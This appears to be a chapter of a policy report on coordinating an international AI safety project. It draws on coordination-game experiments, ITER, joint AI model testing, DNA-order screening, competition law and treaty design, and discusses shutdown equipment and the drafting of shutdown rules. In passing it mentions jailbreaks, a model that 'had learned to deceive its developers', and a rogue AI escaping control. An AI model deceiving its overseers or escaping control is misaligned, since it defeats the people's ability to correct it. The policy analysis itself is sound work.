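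States can also have prizes to win, most obviously in a race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that critics of international restraint usually describe. They start from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might attack to stop the project, and a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. A state that accepts the premise should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and should race only if it expects others to.

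Whether that is right depends on how large the dangers are compared with the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe very much, both race, a region that includes the prisoner's dilemma. With more fear, they are in an assurance game, where each will pause if it is confident the other will too. With still more fear, both pause without that confidence. In a fourth region, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

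By a rough calculation, much simpler than their model, a 15% risk of catastrophe makes racing a bad bet once the catastrophe is about six times as bad as a safe win is good (0.85 ÷ 0.15 is 5.7). This assumes a state that is sure to win the race and would gain nothing by pausing. The 15% is a loose estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. Governments act on the risk they perceive, so two governments looking at the same technology may see different payoffs from racing and pausing.

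### Why large groups fall to the lowest effort

An assurance game ought to be easy, because everyone wants the same outcome and nobody gains by cheating. The best-known evidence that it can be hard comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put undergraduates into groups of 14 to 16 and had each one privately choose an effort from 1 to 7. A student's payoff in dollars for each round was

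0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got only $0.10. The students couldn't talk, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest choice.

After the third round, the lowest choice was 1 in all seven groups. Crawford reports that 72% of the students had dropped to 1 within ten rounds. They had evidently understood the rules, because when the experimenters made effort free, 96% were choosing 7 by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84% fell to 1 within five rounds. Students who kept the same partner did far better, and 12 of the 14 pairs settled on 7. When students changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

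The multiplication from Kremer's chain helps explain the collapse. Suppose that each of the other players is 95% likely to choose 7 and will otherwise choose 1. A student with one partner has a 95% chance that the partner chooses 7. In a group of 16, the chance that all 15 others choose 7 is only 46%. At these payoffs, a student does better by choosing 1 than 7 when that chance is below half. The group can therefore fail without anyone being selfish or foolish, if each person has a small doubt about each of the others.

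*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected results from several experiments of this type. By the fifth round, 86% of pairs were at the highest level, compared with 18% of groups of three and none of the groups of six. Four-fifths of the groups of six, and every group of eight or more, were at the lowest level. The five actors in the running example fall between the groups of three and six, which isn't encouraging for a part like C.

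### What restores coordination

Weber guessed that large firms can exist, even though large groups fail so reliably, because most firms start small. He tested this with groups of 12 students, using the same payoffs minus 40 cents. In five groups that started at full size, the lowest choice fell to 1. The other groups started with two students, who played several rounds before the rest joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these groups, newcomers could see the results of all earlier rounds. Five of the nine kept the lowest choice at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size, and in three of those five the lowest choice was still 7 when the group reached full size. In three further groups, newcomers did not know the earlier results, and the lowest choice in all three fell to 1 before the group had more than eight members.

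Growth is an unreliable remedy, since four of the nine informed groups still ended badly. In one of them, the students came to expect the lowest choice to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and chose accordingly. Weber also describes four sessions in which a student manager decided how fast the group grew. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, but two started over, went more slowly, and reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7. A safety project could similarly start with two actors and admit others once it has a record they can inspect, although it would still need to give members reasons to stay.

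People can also form successful groups without a manager. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players leave and merge groups in a weakest-link game where larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups that worked well. Small founding groups seemed to set a norm of full effort and of not panicking when results briefly dipped. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, found that raising the benefit of coordination helped groups that had already failed to coordinate, but large increases worked no better than small ones.

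Talking is the easiest remedy for coordination failure. In their survey *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) list experiments in which players coordinated much better when they could announce their intentions, including some with the same payoffs under which the original large groups had failed. They conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Weber is less optimistic about talking and cites experiments in which large groups struggled even when they could communicate. The results seem to depend on what people can say and who hears it. Talking should also help more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma, because someone who promises to do their part, and is believed, has a reason to keep the promise.

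### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Negotiating states can talk to each other, so an experiment that allows communication models their situation more closely. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a joint project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before choosing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

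An equal share of the target was 15 chips, which cost a student €6. If the other nine contributed their shares, a student who withheld theirs would save €6 but lose €15 because the group would miss the target. In this assurance game, eight of the ten groups reached the target, and in each of the two that missed it, one student had contributed far less than promised. When the target was still 150 chips but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it.

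When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel set it only after everyone had chosen, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss, whether or not they knew how large it would be. Sixteen had contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had chances of between 7% and 20%. With a known loss of €15, groups contributed an average of 77 chips, about half the 151 contributed by groups that knew the threshold. Yet these students had proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold. Of the students who didn't know it, 82% gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% of those who did.

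The uncertain threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Once a group has 100 chips, each further chip reduces the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to every member. Each chip also pays every member 5 cents regardless, so someone who spends €1 on a chip gets back 20 cents, while the ten members together get €2. The group would therefore like everyone to buy more chips, but each member would rather someone else bought them.

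A little uncertainty needn't have this effect. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a theoretical prediction that cooperation succeeds when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fails when it is wide. At the prices in the 2012 experiment, the dividing line would be a range of about 15 chips. Within a range of that size, each chip reduces its buyer's expected loss by a fifteenth of €15, just enough to repay its €1 cost.

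### From students to states, and from climate to AI

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums. Devetag and Ortmann complain that coordination researchers have paid little attention to whether their results hold elsewhere. States differ from students in ways that could make coordination easier. They know who the others are, have long histories together and can negotiate for years. They also decide through cabinets and ministries, and Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010) found in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* that teams coordinated with each other more efficiently than individuals did. But the students all had the same payoffs and could see them in a table, whereas X and Y may disagree about what a shutdown device is worth, lie about it, and change governments halfway through the project.

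The experiments are therefore better evidence about which changes help or hurt than about how often real projects will fail. It is reasonable to expect that adding members makes a weakest-link project more fragile, because this follows from arithmetic and does not depend on the participants being students. Weber's figures do not show, however, that a group of eight states is bound to do badly. The finding about uncertain thresholds also has some support from real negotiations. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries recognised a limit of two degrees of warming but, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out, pledged cuts that virtually guaranteed they would miss it.

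For AI, the threshold is at least as uncertain. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before its makers could lose control of it, or what share of the world's data centres would need shutdown equipment to stop one that had escaped. If the students are any guide, disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be may damage cooperation less, because they still reached the target when the size of the loss was uncertain. Research that narrowed down where the danger begins could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, as well as better informed.

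Governments can agree on a limit without knowing the true threshold for disaster, as they would under the treaty limiting computing power that Finke examines. But a state that trained a model slightly above the limit would have little reason to expect a disaster, so fear of one wouldn't keep it within the limit. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest this is why climate negotiators wanted scientists to identify the threshold, since a line chosen by politicians would not be credible.

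A project's design can create some certainty. If part D takes effect only when both X and Y have signed, each knows that its signature is necessary, no matter where the danger from AI begins. Some uncertainty can also help. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes states more willing to pause, because a state that races might take the risk and gain nothing. That reason for restraint will weaken as AI improves, even if nobody has learned where the danger begins.

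## Dividing the work among governments and firms

Planners can divide a joint project in three ways:

- **By component.** Each participant makes a different piece of one thing. In the running example, the chip maker builds shutdown devices and the cloud company fits them.
- **By territory or firm.** Each participant does the same job at home, as States X and Y do when they register their own data centres.
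- **By function.** One participant writes the standards, another tests whether people meet them, and another enforces them.

The way the work is divided determines where one partner's work has to fit with another's. This affects what the partners must agree on, how much they reveal to each other and what is likely to go wrong.

| Division | What partners must agree on | What they reveal | How it tends to fail |
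|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Exact specifications, delivery dates and who pays for changes | Designs where the pieces meet, and weaknesses in their factories | One late or badly fitting piece holds up the rest |
| Territory or firm | A minimum standard and a way to compare results | Very little, unless somebody checks | The danger moves to whoever does the job worst |
| Function | What a test result means and what should follow from it | Whatever the tester needs to see | A tester finds a problem and nobody acts, or an enforcer misreads the finding |

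### Building a reactor from national contributions

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is probably the most complete example of rival powers dividing the work on a machine by component. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to ITER, Europe originally took on about 45.5% of the work and the other six members about 9.1% each. The members agreed to deliver 90% of their contributions as components and buildings instead of money.

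ITER explains that its members wanted their own industries to learn how to make fusion components because they were preparing to build demonstration reactors at home. They therefore divided the manufacturing among themselves, although it would have been simpler to give a central office the money and let it buy each piece from the best factory. Every member receives all the scientific results and intellectual property, however small its share, but a country gets manufacturing experience only by making something.

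This arrangement weakens the central organisation. Each member has an agency with its own staff and budget, which signs contracts directly with manufacturers. The central organisation has to fit the pieces together, but most of the factories that make them work for the members' agencies.

The worst trouble came from the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. It consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres tall and weighing 440 tonnes, and manufacturers must build them to tolerances of a few millimetres. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that South Korea was originally responsible for two sectors and took over two more from Europe in 2016, leaving Europe with five.

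In May 2022 engineers lowered the first module, a sector with its heat shield and two magnet coils, into the reactor pit. They later had to remove it. Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues report in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* that the first three sectors to arrive had badly misshapen edges where they were meant to join. The edges varied too much for the automatic welding machines, and some tools would have hit the steel. In a presentation with the same title, Noh (2025) traces the fault to the factory, where the manufacturer cut the edges of each sector's four segments before welding the segments together and did not allow for the steel shrinking during welding.

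So the mismatch between sectors didn't come from two countries reading the drawings differently. The first three sectors all came from South Korea, and Becoulet, of the ITER Organization, includes a sector at a European supplier's works in a list of repairs. Dividing the work by component probably made the mistake more expensive, though, because the people who needed the edges to match were far from the people cutting them.

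Separately, chlorine left over from manufacturing had cracked some of the heat shields' cooling pipes. Tests found three leaks in about 1 km of pipe around the reactor's side openings. The other 23 km or so didn't leak, but engineers found shallow cracks there too and decided to replace all of it.

The team had first hoped to repair the edges in the pit and make joining plates to fit the uneven gaps. Instead it dismantled the module, despite expecting a delay of about three years, because nobody could reach the shield again once the vessel and magnets enclosed it. Some shield panels then corroded further on the way to the repair shop. After a customs inspection, they were exposed to damp air at a port, and their silver coating was thinner than specified. As a backup, ITER started making two new shields while it repaired two old ones.

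These faults explain only part of ITER's delay. When construction began in 2010, the target for first plasma was 2018, and in 2016 the members moved it to 2025. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* notes that project leaders warned in 2020, before anyone had found the defects, that they would miss that date too. The plan ITER announced in 2024 has research starting in 2034 and moves the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel in most designs for fusion power stations, from 2035 to 2039. ITER's director-general put the plan's extra cost at about €5 billion. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts the cost of the whole project at €22 billion.

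The work has gone better since then. Europe delivered the last large component in October 2026. On 25 and 26 November the crew lowered the seventh module between two already in place, with less than 5 cm to spare on each side. The last two should be installed by the second quarter of 2027, about six months ahead of the 2024 plan, and welders can then join the sectors into a ring.

A project like this is hard to leave, and its members are hard to expel. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that the European Union still relies on Russian expertise and technology at ITER despite its sanctions. That durability would be valuable in a safety project, but ITER's slowness would be harder to accept. A fusion reactor that starts sixteen years late can still do everything its designers wanted, but shutdown equipment delayed that long may arrive after the disaster it was supposed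 to prevent.

### Sharing out functions among the AI institutes

Governments have a modest arrangement for sharing the work of testing AI. In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes, whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. The institutes develop methods and run tests together, and governments and companies are responsible for acting on the findings. China isn't a member, so the network provides little evidence about whether rivals can cooperate.

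In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and reflects a narrower focus on measuring what AI can do. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the American standards agency, lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence among the aims of American participation.

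The network has carried out three joint tests:

| Test | Who led | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School arithmetic, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Requests involving five kinds of harm, in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore for leaks and fraud, Britain for hacking | Two anonymous models in each strand, plus two as judges for leaks and fraud | About 1,500 leak and fraud tasks in nine languages, and two public sets of hacking tasks |

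In the first test, three institutes gave the same model the same arithmetic problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared their code and transcripts, and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different methods to extract the answers from the text. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, although neither team had made an error. The gap arose largely because the Americans had put more work into their instructions and asked the model to reason step by step.

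Gaps of this size would matter if a law depended on the result. Suppose a government required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80 on a test of a dangerous skill. With a spread like the one on the reading test, the same model would need the safeguards if the American team tested it but not if the British team did.

The second test largely avoided this problem because Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages on its own software, although Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language. The partners translated over 6,000 prompts and checked the answers in their own languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) found that safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. Models were worst at resisting jailbreaks,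 which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The results come from a single run in each language, and in most languages only a few people checked the answers.

Central control limits what the other partners can decide and verify themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) points out that Kenya's team checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Anyone can download these two models, so Kenya could in principle have run its own test. With a secret frontier model, it would have had to rely on Singapore's results.

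The third test covered agents, which are harder to assess because they take many steps and use tools. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, agents working in English passed about 40% of the safety tasks on leaks and fraud. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with up to 99% in the earlier conversational test. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and topics. The AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 23% to 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient.

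In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office each varied the settings to see how the results changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use hardly helped, but one model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its output. The agents also ran into faults in their simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, and such faults may make a model look safer than it is.

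In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises testers to decide in advance what they want to measure, run each question several times, keep full records and check AI judges' scores against human ones. It also advises reserving perhaps 20–30% of the questions for the final score, so that testers don't adjust their methods to suit those questions.

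The document leaves out most of what a safety project would need, including tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether AI helps people do harm. It also doesn't say what testers with little money should do first. The most important omission for dividing the work by function is guidance on interpreting results, which an enforcer needs in order to act on a tester's findings. Two institutes may agree on how to obtain a score of 80 but disagree about whether that score is dangerous.

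UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next round of guidance will pay particular attention to agents. It also describes a Canadian proposal that testers publish their aims and methods but withhold hazardous details. Companies use the network's work. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, cites the multilingual test in a briefing on jailbreaks, though the Forum's members are free to ignore the findings.

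### Screening DNA orders firm by firm

Companies that make DNA to order have divided a safety task by firm. Customers send them genetic sequences to manufacture and ship, and a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. Many companies therefore compare orders with lists of hazardous sequences and check who the customer is, each doing much the same job for its own orders.

A customer refused by one gene synthesis supplier can try another, so safety depends on the least careful supplier. Competition makes this worse, because a careful supplier pays for the screening and loses the sale, perhaps without making anyone safer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of large suppliers, has followed a common screening protocol since 2009 and says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity, but a determined customer needs only one willing supplier outside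 the group.

Governments could close this gap by making screening compulsory, but they have been slow to do so. American rules drafted in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one.

The companies did manage a difficult joint update of their screening software. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft, including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, found that AI tools for designing proteins had exposed a weakness in the software. Publishing the details at once would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse them, and telling only one supplier would have left the others vulnerable. The researchers therefore followed the computer security custom of warning a software's makers privately and giving them time to fix a flaw before announcing it.

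The researchers brought in large suppliers, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, along with developers of the screening software. They tested several screening tools on the same computer-generated designs, without making any of the proteins, and the developers then wrote and distributed improvements. The group reported in *Science* in October 2025 that the improved tools caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

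The public article omits the sensitive details. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the data and some of the code, sorted by hazard level. Researchers who want access must say who they are and what they intend to do, and experts review their requests. Suppliers therefore don't have to trust a competitor with the material, and other scientists can still check the work.

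This was easier than most safety projects because many suppliers use software from a few developers, so one improvement can protect many firms. Also, nobody had to reveal a customer's order to a competitor or give up much business. But the update did nothing about suppliers that don't screen at all.

Stopping refused customers from trying other suppliers would be harder. Suppliers could warn each other about suspicious orders, but an order may reveal a customer's confidential research. If the suppliers also agreed to refuse the same people, competition law could apply because they would be acting together against a customer.

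### Legal walls between partners

Competition law forbids many agreements between rival companies, even when their aim is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose rules prevented its members from competing on price, rejecting the society's defence that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler, during technical meetings, not to compete over cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement.

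The effect on competition therefore depends largely on what the companies agree to do. An AI developer that tells a rival about a software flaw is unlikely to affect prices or limit the choice of products. If several developers promise to delay their next models, or several cloud companies refuse to serve a developer they consider careless, they restrict what customers can buy. The two cloud companies in the earlier payoff table would both gain from an agreement to fit shutdown equipment, but it might well raise both companies' prices. State X could remove the need for an agreement by making the equipment compulsory.

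American companies entered 2026 with less official guidance on agreements with competitors than they had two years earlier, because the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on such collaboration in December 2024. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. The law also may not cover a warning that a model had learned to deceive its developers.

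The uncertainty hasn't prevented all cooperation. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. These arrangements don't require any company to hold back a product, so they avoid the most serious legal risk, but they also don't reduce the companies' incentive to race.

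Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under American rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen may count as an export even within the United States. Published information is generally exempt. A company might therefore be free to publish a method for making models safer, but need a licence to discuss the design of an advanced chip with engineers from a rival state. The United States has been less strict about models than about chips. In May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply, the Commerce Department abandoned a rule requiring licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed models.

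Secrecy rules also limit what governments can tell companies. Government weapons experts may know which information an AI must never reveal, but they can't simply give a list of it to a company whose staff lack security clearances. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic found a partial solution. The agency provided signs of dangerous conversations that it was allowed to share, and Anthropic used them to build a filter without seeing the underlying secrets.

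A company can lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable care to guard it. The AI institutes mostly avoided this problem by using public test questions and models that anyone can download. A project to control the most advanced AI couldn't do that. Its partners would need confidentiality agreements, or an outside body that could examine the secrets without passing them on.

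### Allocating the four parts

The running example needs a mixture of the three divisions:

- **(A) Repairing critical software** should begin with a division by function. Until the repairs are in place, a neutral body like the one in Geneva could hold the details of the flaws that the AI developer finds, and give each one only to the people who have to fix it. The developer shouldn't simply hand everything to X's government, because an unrepaired flaw in Y's power grid is also a weapon against Y.
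- **(B) Registering large data centres** suits a division by territory. X and Y would need a common definition of a large data centre and a common unit of computing power. The chip maker would have to report its deliveries in the same unit, preferably to a body that could compare them with the registers without revealing its customers.
- **(C) Installing shutdown equipment** looks like a job to divide by component, with the chip maker supplying every device. But Y would have good reason to refuse a device from X that could switch off its data centres. A common specification would let Y's manufacturers build the devices for Y, which would also reduce the amount of controlled technology that has to cross the border. After ITER's experience, it would be wise to test one device in one building in each state before anyone orders hundreds.
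- **(D) Agreeing who may order a shutdown** calls for a division by function. The two states write the rule, technical experts assess the evidence that an AI has gone rogue, and whoever runs a data centre carries out the order.

The hardest handoff is between C and D, where evidence from one state has to lead to a shutdown in the other. X's experts might have to convince Y's officials within hours, using evidence that could reveal X's intelligence methods or a company's trade secrets. Even three friendly institutes had to compare code and transcripts to find out why their arithmetic scores for one model differed by six points. X and Y would have less time and less reason to trust each other, and a mistake could shut down a bank or a hospital.

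A good specification can ensure that the device works when someone in Y presses the button, but it can't ensure that Y will accept X's reasons for pressing it. The two states could agree in advance on a few clear grounds for a shutdown, such as copies of a stolen model running in a registered data centre, and hold joint exercises to practise assessing the evidence. A rogue AI might still do something that the agreed grounds don't cover.

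## Getting each actor to commit

In the running example, the cloud company might think shutdown equipment is an excellent idea and still not install any. It may hope to free-ride, because if its competitors install the equipment, it gets much of the safety and saves the money. It may be afraid of putting an expensive device in every building when no competitor follows. Or it may be waiting for another company to go first. Every company has a reason to wait, because whoever installs the first device will discover its faults, and later buyers will get a cheaper and better one.

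These motives need different remedies. A company that is afraid of joining alone is in an assurance game, so a believable promise from the others is enough. A free rider would welcome the same promise and still stay out, so someone has to make staying out less attractive. If actors are waiting for someone else to go first, a deadline or a subsidy for the first to join can end the wait. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these motives apart, because a free rider has an incentive to claim that it is only waiting for the others.

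### Why only four states join

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett showed how free-riding limits treaties between states when no court can force them to comply. Such a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A simple version of his model has ten identical states. Acting lowers a state's payoff by 3 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. A state that acts alone loses 2, so none does. If all ten act, each gains 10 − 3 = 7.

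Now suppose k states form a coalition and do whatever is best for the coalition. Each member's action is worth k to the coalition and costs 3, so members act only if k is greater than 3. Each member then earns k − 3, and each outsider earns k.

- **Three members** would earn 3 − 3 = 0 by acting, so they don't bother.
- **Four members** earn 1 each. If one leaves, the other three stop acting and the leaver gets nothing, so it stays.
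- **Five members** earn 2 each. If one leaves, the other four carry on and the leaver gets 4, so it leaves.

Larger coalitions have the same problem as the coalition of five. If all ten states join, each earns 7 but could get 9 by leaving. Only the coalition of four is stable, and its members earn 1 each while the six outsiders earn 4 each. The ten states together get 28, compared with 70 if they all cooperated. Every state would also prefer to be an outsider, so even the coalition of four may take a long time to form as states wait for each other to join.

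If acting costs 8, nine of the ten states join, and all ten together earn 18 out of a possible 20. If it costs 1.5, only two join, and the ten earn 17 out of a possible 85. Barrett reached the discouraging conclusion that a self-enforcing treaty tends to attract many members only when they have little to gain from cooperating.

### Charging the outsiders

The model leaves out anything members might do to outsiders. Suppose each member restricts trade with every outsider, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5 per member, and members act regardless of what an undecided state does. If m other states are already in, the undecided state gets a payoff of (m + 1) − 3 by joining and m − 0.5m by staying out.

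| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no penalty | Payoff from staying out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 |

The penalty turns a free-riding problem into an assurance game. Once five other states have joined, each remaining state does better by joining too, and a treaty with all ten members is stable because a member that left would see its payoff drop from 7 to 4.5. But a treaty with no members is also stable, so somebody still has to assemble the first six states.

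A treaty can use conditional commitments, which are promises that bind only if specific others, or enough others, make them too. If the treaty takes effect only when six states have ratified it, a state risks nothing by ratifying early, because no state has to contribute before the sixth ratifies. Once six have ratified, each member earns 3 and the remaining states have a reason to join.

This works only if outsiders believe the members will enforce the penalty. The table assumes that the penalty doesn't hurt the members, but a trade ban usually hurts both sides. If the members would lose more from the ban than they would gain by bringing the outsider in, the outsider may expect them to abandon it.

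### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combines a penalty with a condition much as the model suggests. It would take effect on 1 January 1989 provided that at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it by then, and enough did. The consumption requirement ensured that early members wouldn't give up the chemicals while most of the market stayed outside, as could have happened if ratification by any eleven parties had been enough. The protocol also named no country whose ratification was essential, so a small consumer couldn't hold up the rest.

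From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. The protocol also provided for a later ban on importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore shrank the market open to non-members. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was keeping to the limits, so a country was not penalized simply for refusing to sign.

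Trade measures alone didn't satisfy the developing countries, which had done little of the damage. The protocol gave them ten extra years to make the cuts, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' additional costs. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol, but later emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 showed that some producers hadn't obeyed it.

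It is debatable how much of this success came from the treaty's design. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that American cuts would be worth making even if no other country followed, because they would prevent so many skin cancers. In the ten-state model, the US would be a state whose own benefit from acting exceeded 3, so it would act without any treaty. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. Montreal is good evidence that trade measures and money can bring reluctant countries into a project that large countries already want, but it is much weaker evidence about how to get the large countries to start.

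### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a much stricter condition. It opened for signature in September 1996 and takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The list makes sense because a test ban would be worth little without the countries able to build bombs, and some nuclear powers didn't want to bind themselves while others remained free.

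The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. India objected to being put on the list without its agreement and refused to sign. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. At the end of that year, more than 170 states had ratified the treaty, but it was still not in force because nine of the 44 were not among them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

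In the ten-state model, requiring all ten to ratify should work, because each state chooses between a payoff of 7 and nothing. But a state with different payoffs may refuse, and if the others keep to the requirement, that one refusal blocks the treaty. India, for example, wanted to keep the option of testing nuclear weapons, and tested them in 1998. The requirement can also fail if a state doubts that the others will keep to it. If nine states have ratified, they would earn 6 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth may hold out in the hope of getting 9.

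The test ban has still had some effect. In the 25 years after it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons, whereas the nuclear powers had carried out about 2,000 tests in the previous half-century. The signatories also built a worldwide network of monitoring stations. But inspectors can't visit suspicious sites under the treaty until it takes effect. Participants in a safety project might likewise carry on with the voluntary parts while the parts that need legal authority wait.

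### Promises that depend on competitors

AI developers already make conditional promises in their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

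Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. An executive explained, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

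Anthropic's policy now separates what the company expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work, fund ambitious security research and publish risk reports with outside review. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which every developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its model. Anthropic won't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, but it has made "competitor-contingent commitments" to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

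A conditional promise like this protects Anthropic from acting alone, but it can't get joint action started. If every developer made the same promise, each could wait until it was confident that the others would act, and none would. The ozone treaty avoided this by setting a single date on which everyone's duties began. Anthropic would also have to decide for itself whether its competitors were doing enough. Others could honestly disagree with its decision, and Anthropic could use it as an excuse not to act.

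The policy suggests one way to make joining more attractive. The recommended security has to keep out the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide regime, so developers inside one wouldn't need to defend their models against each other. This would save members some money that outsiders would still have to spend.

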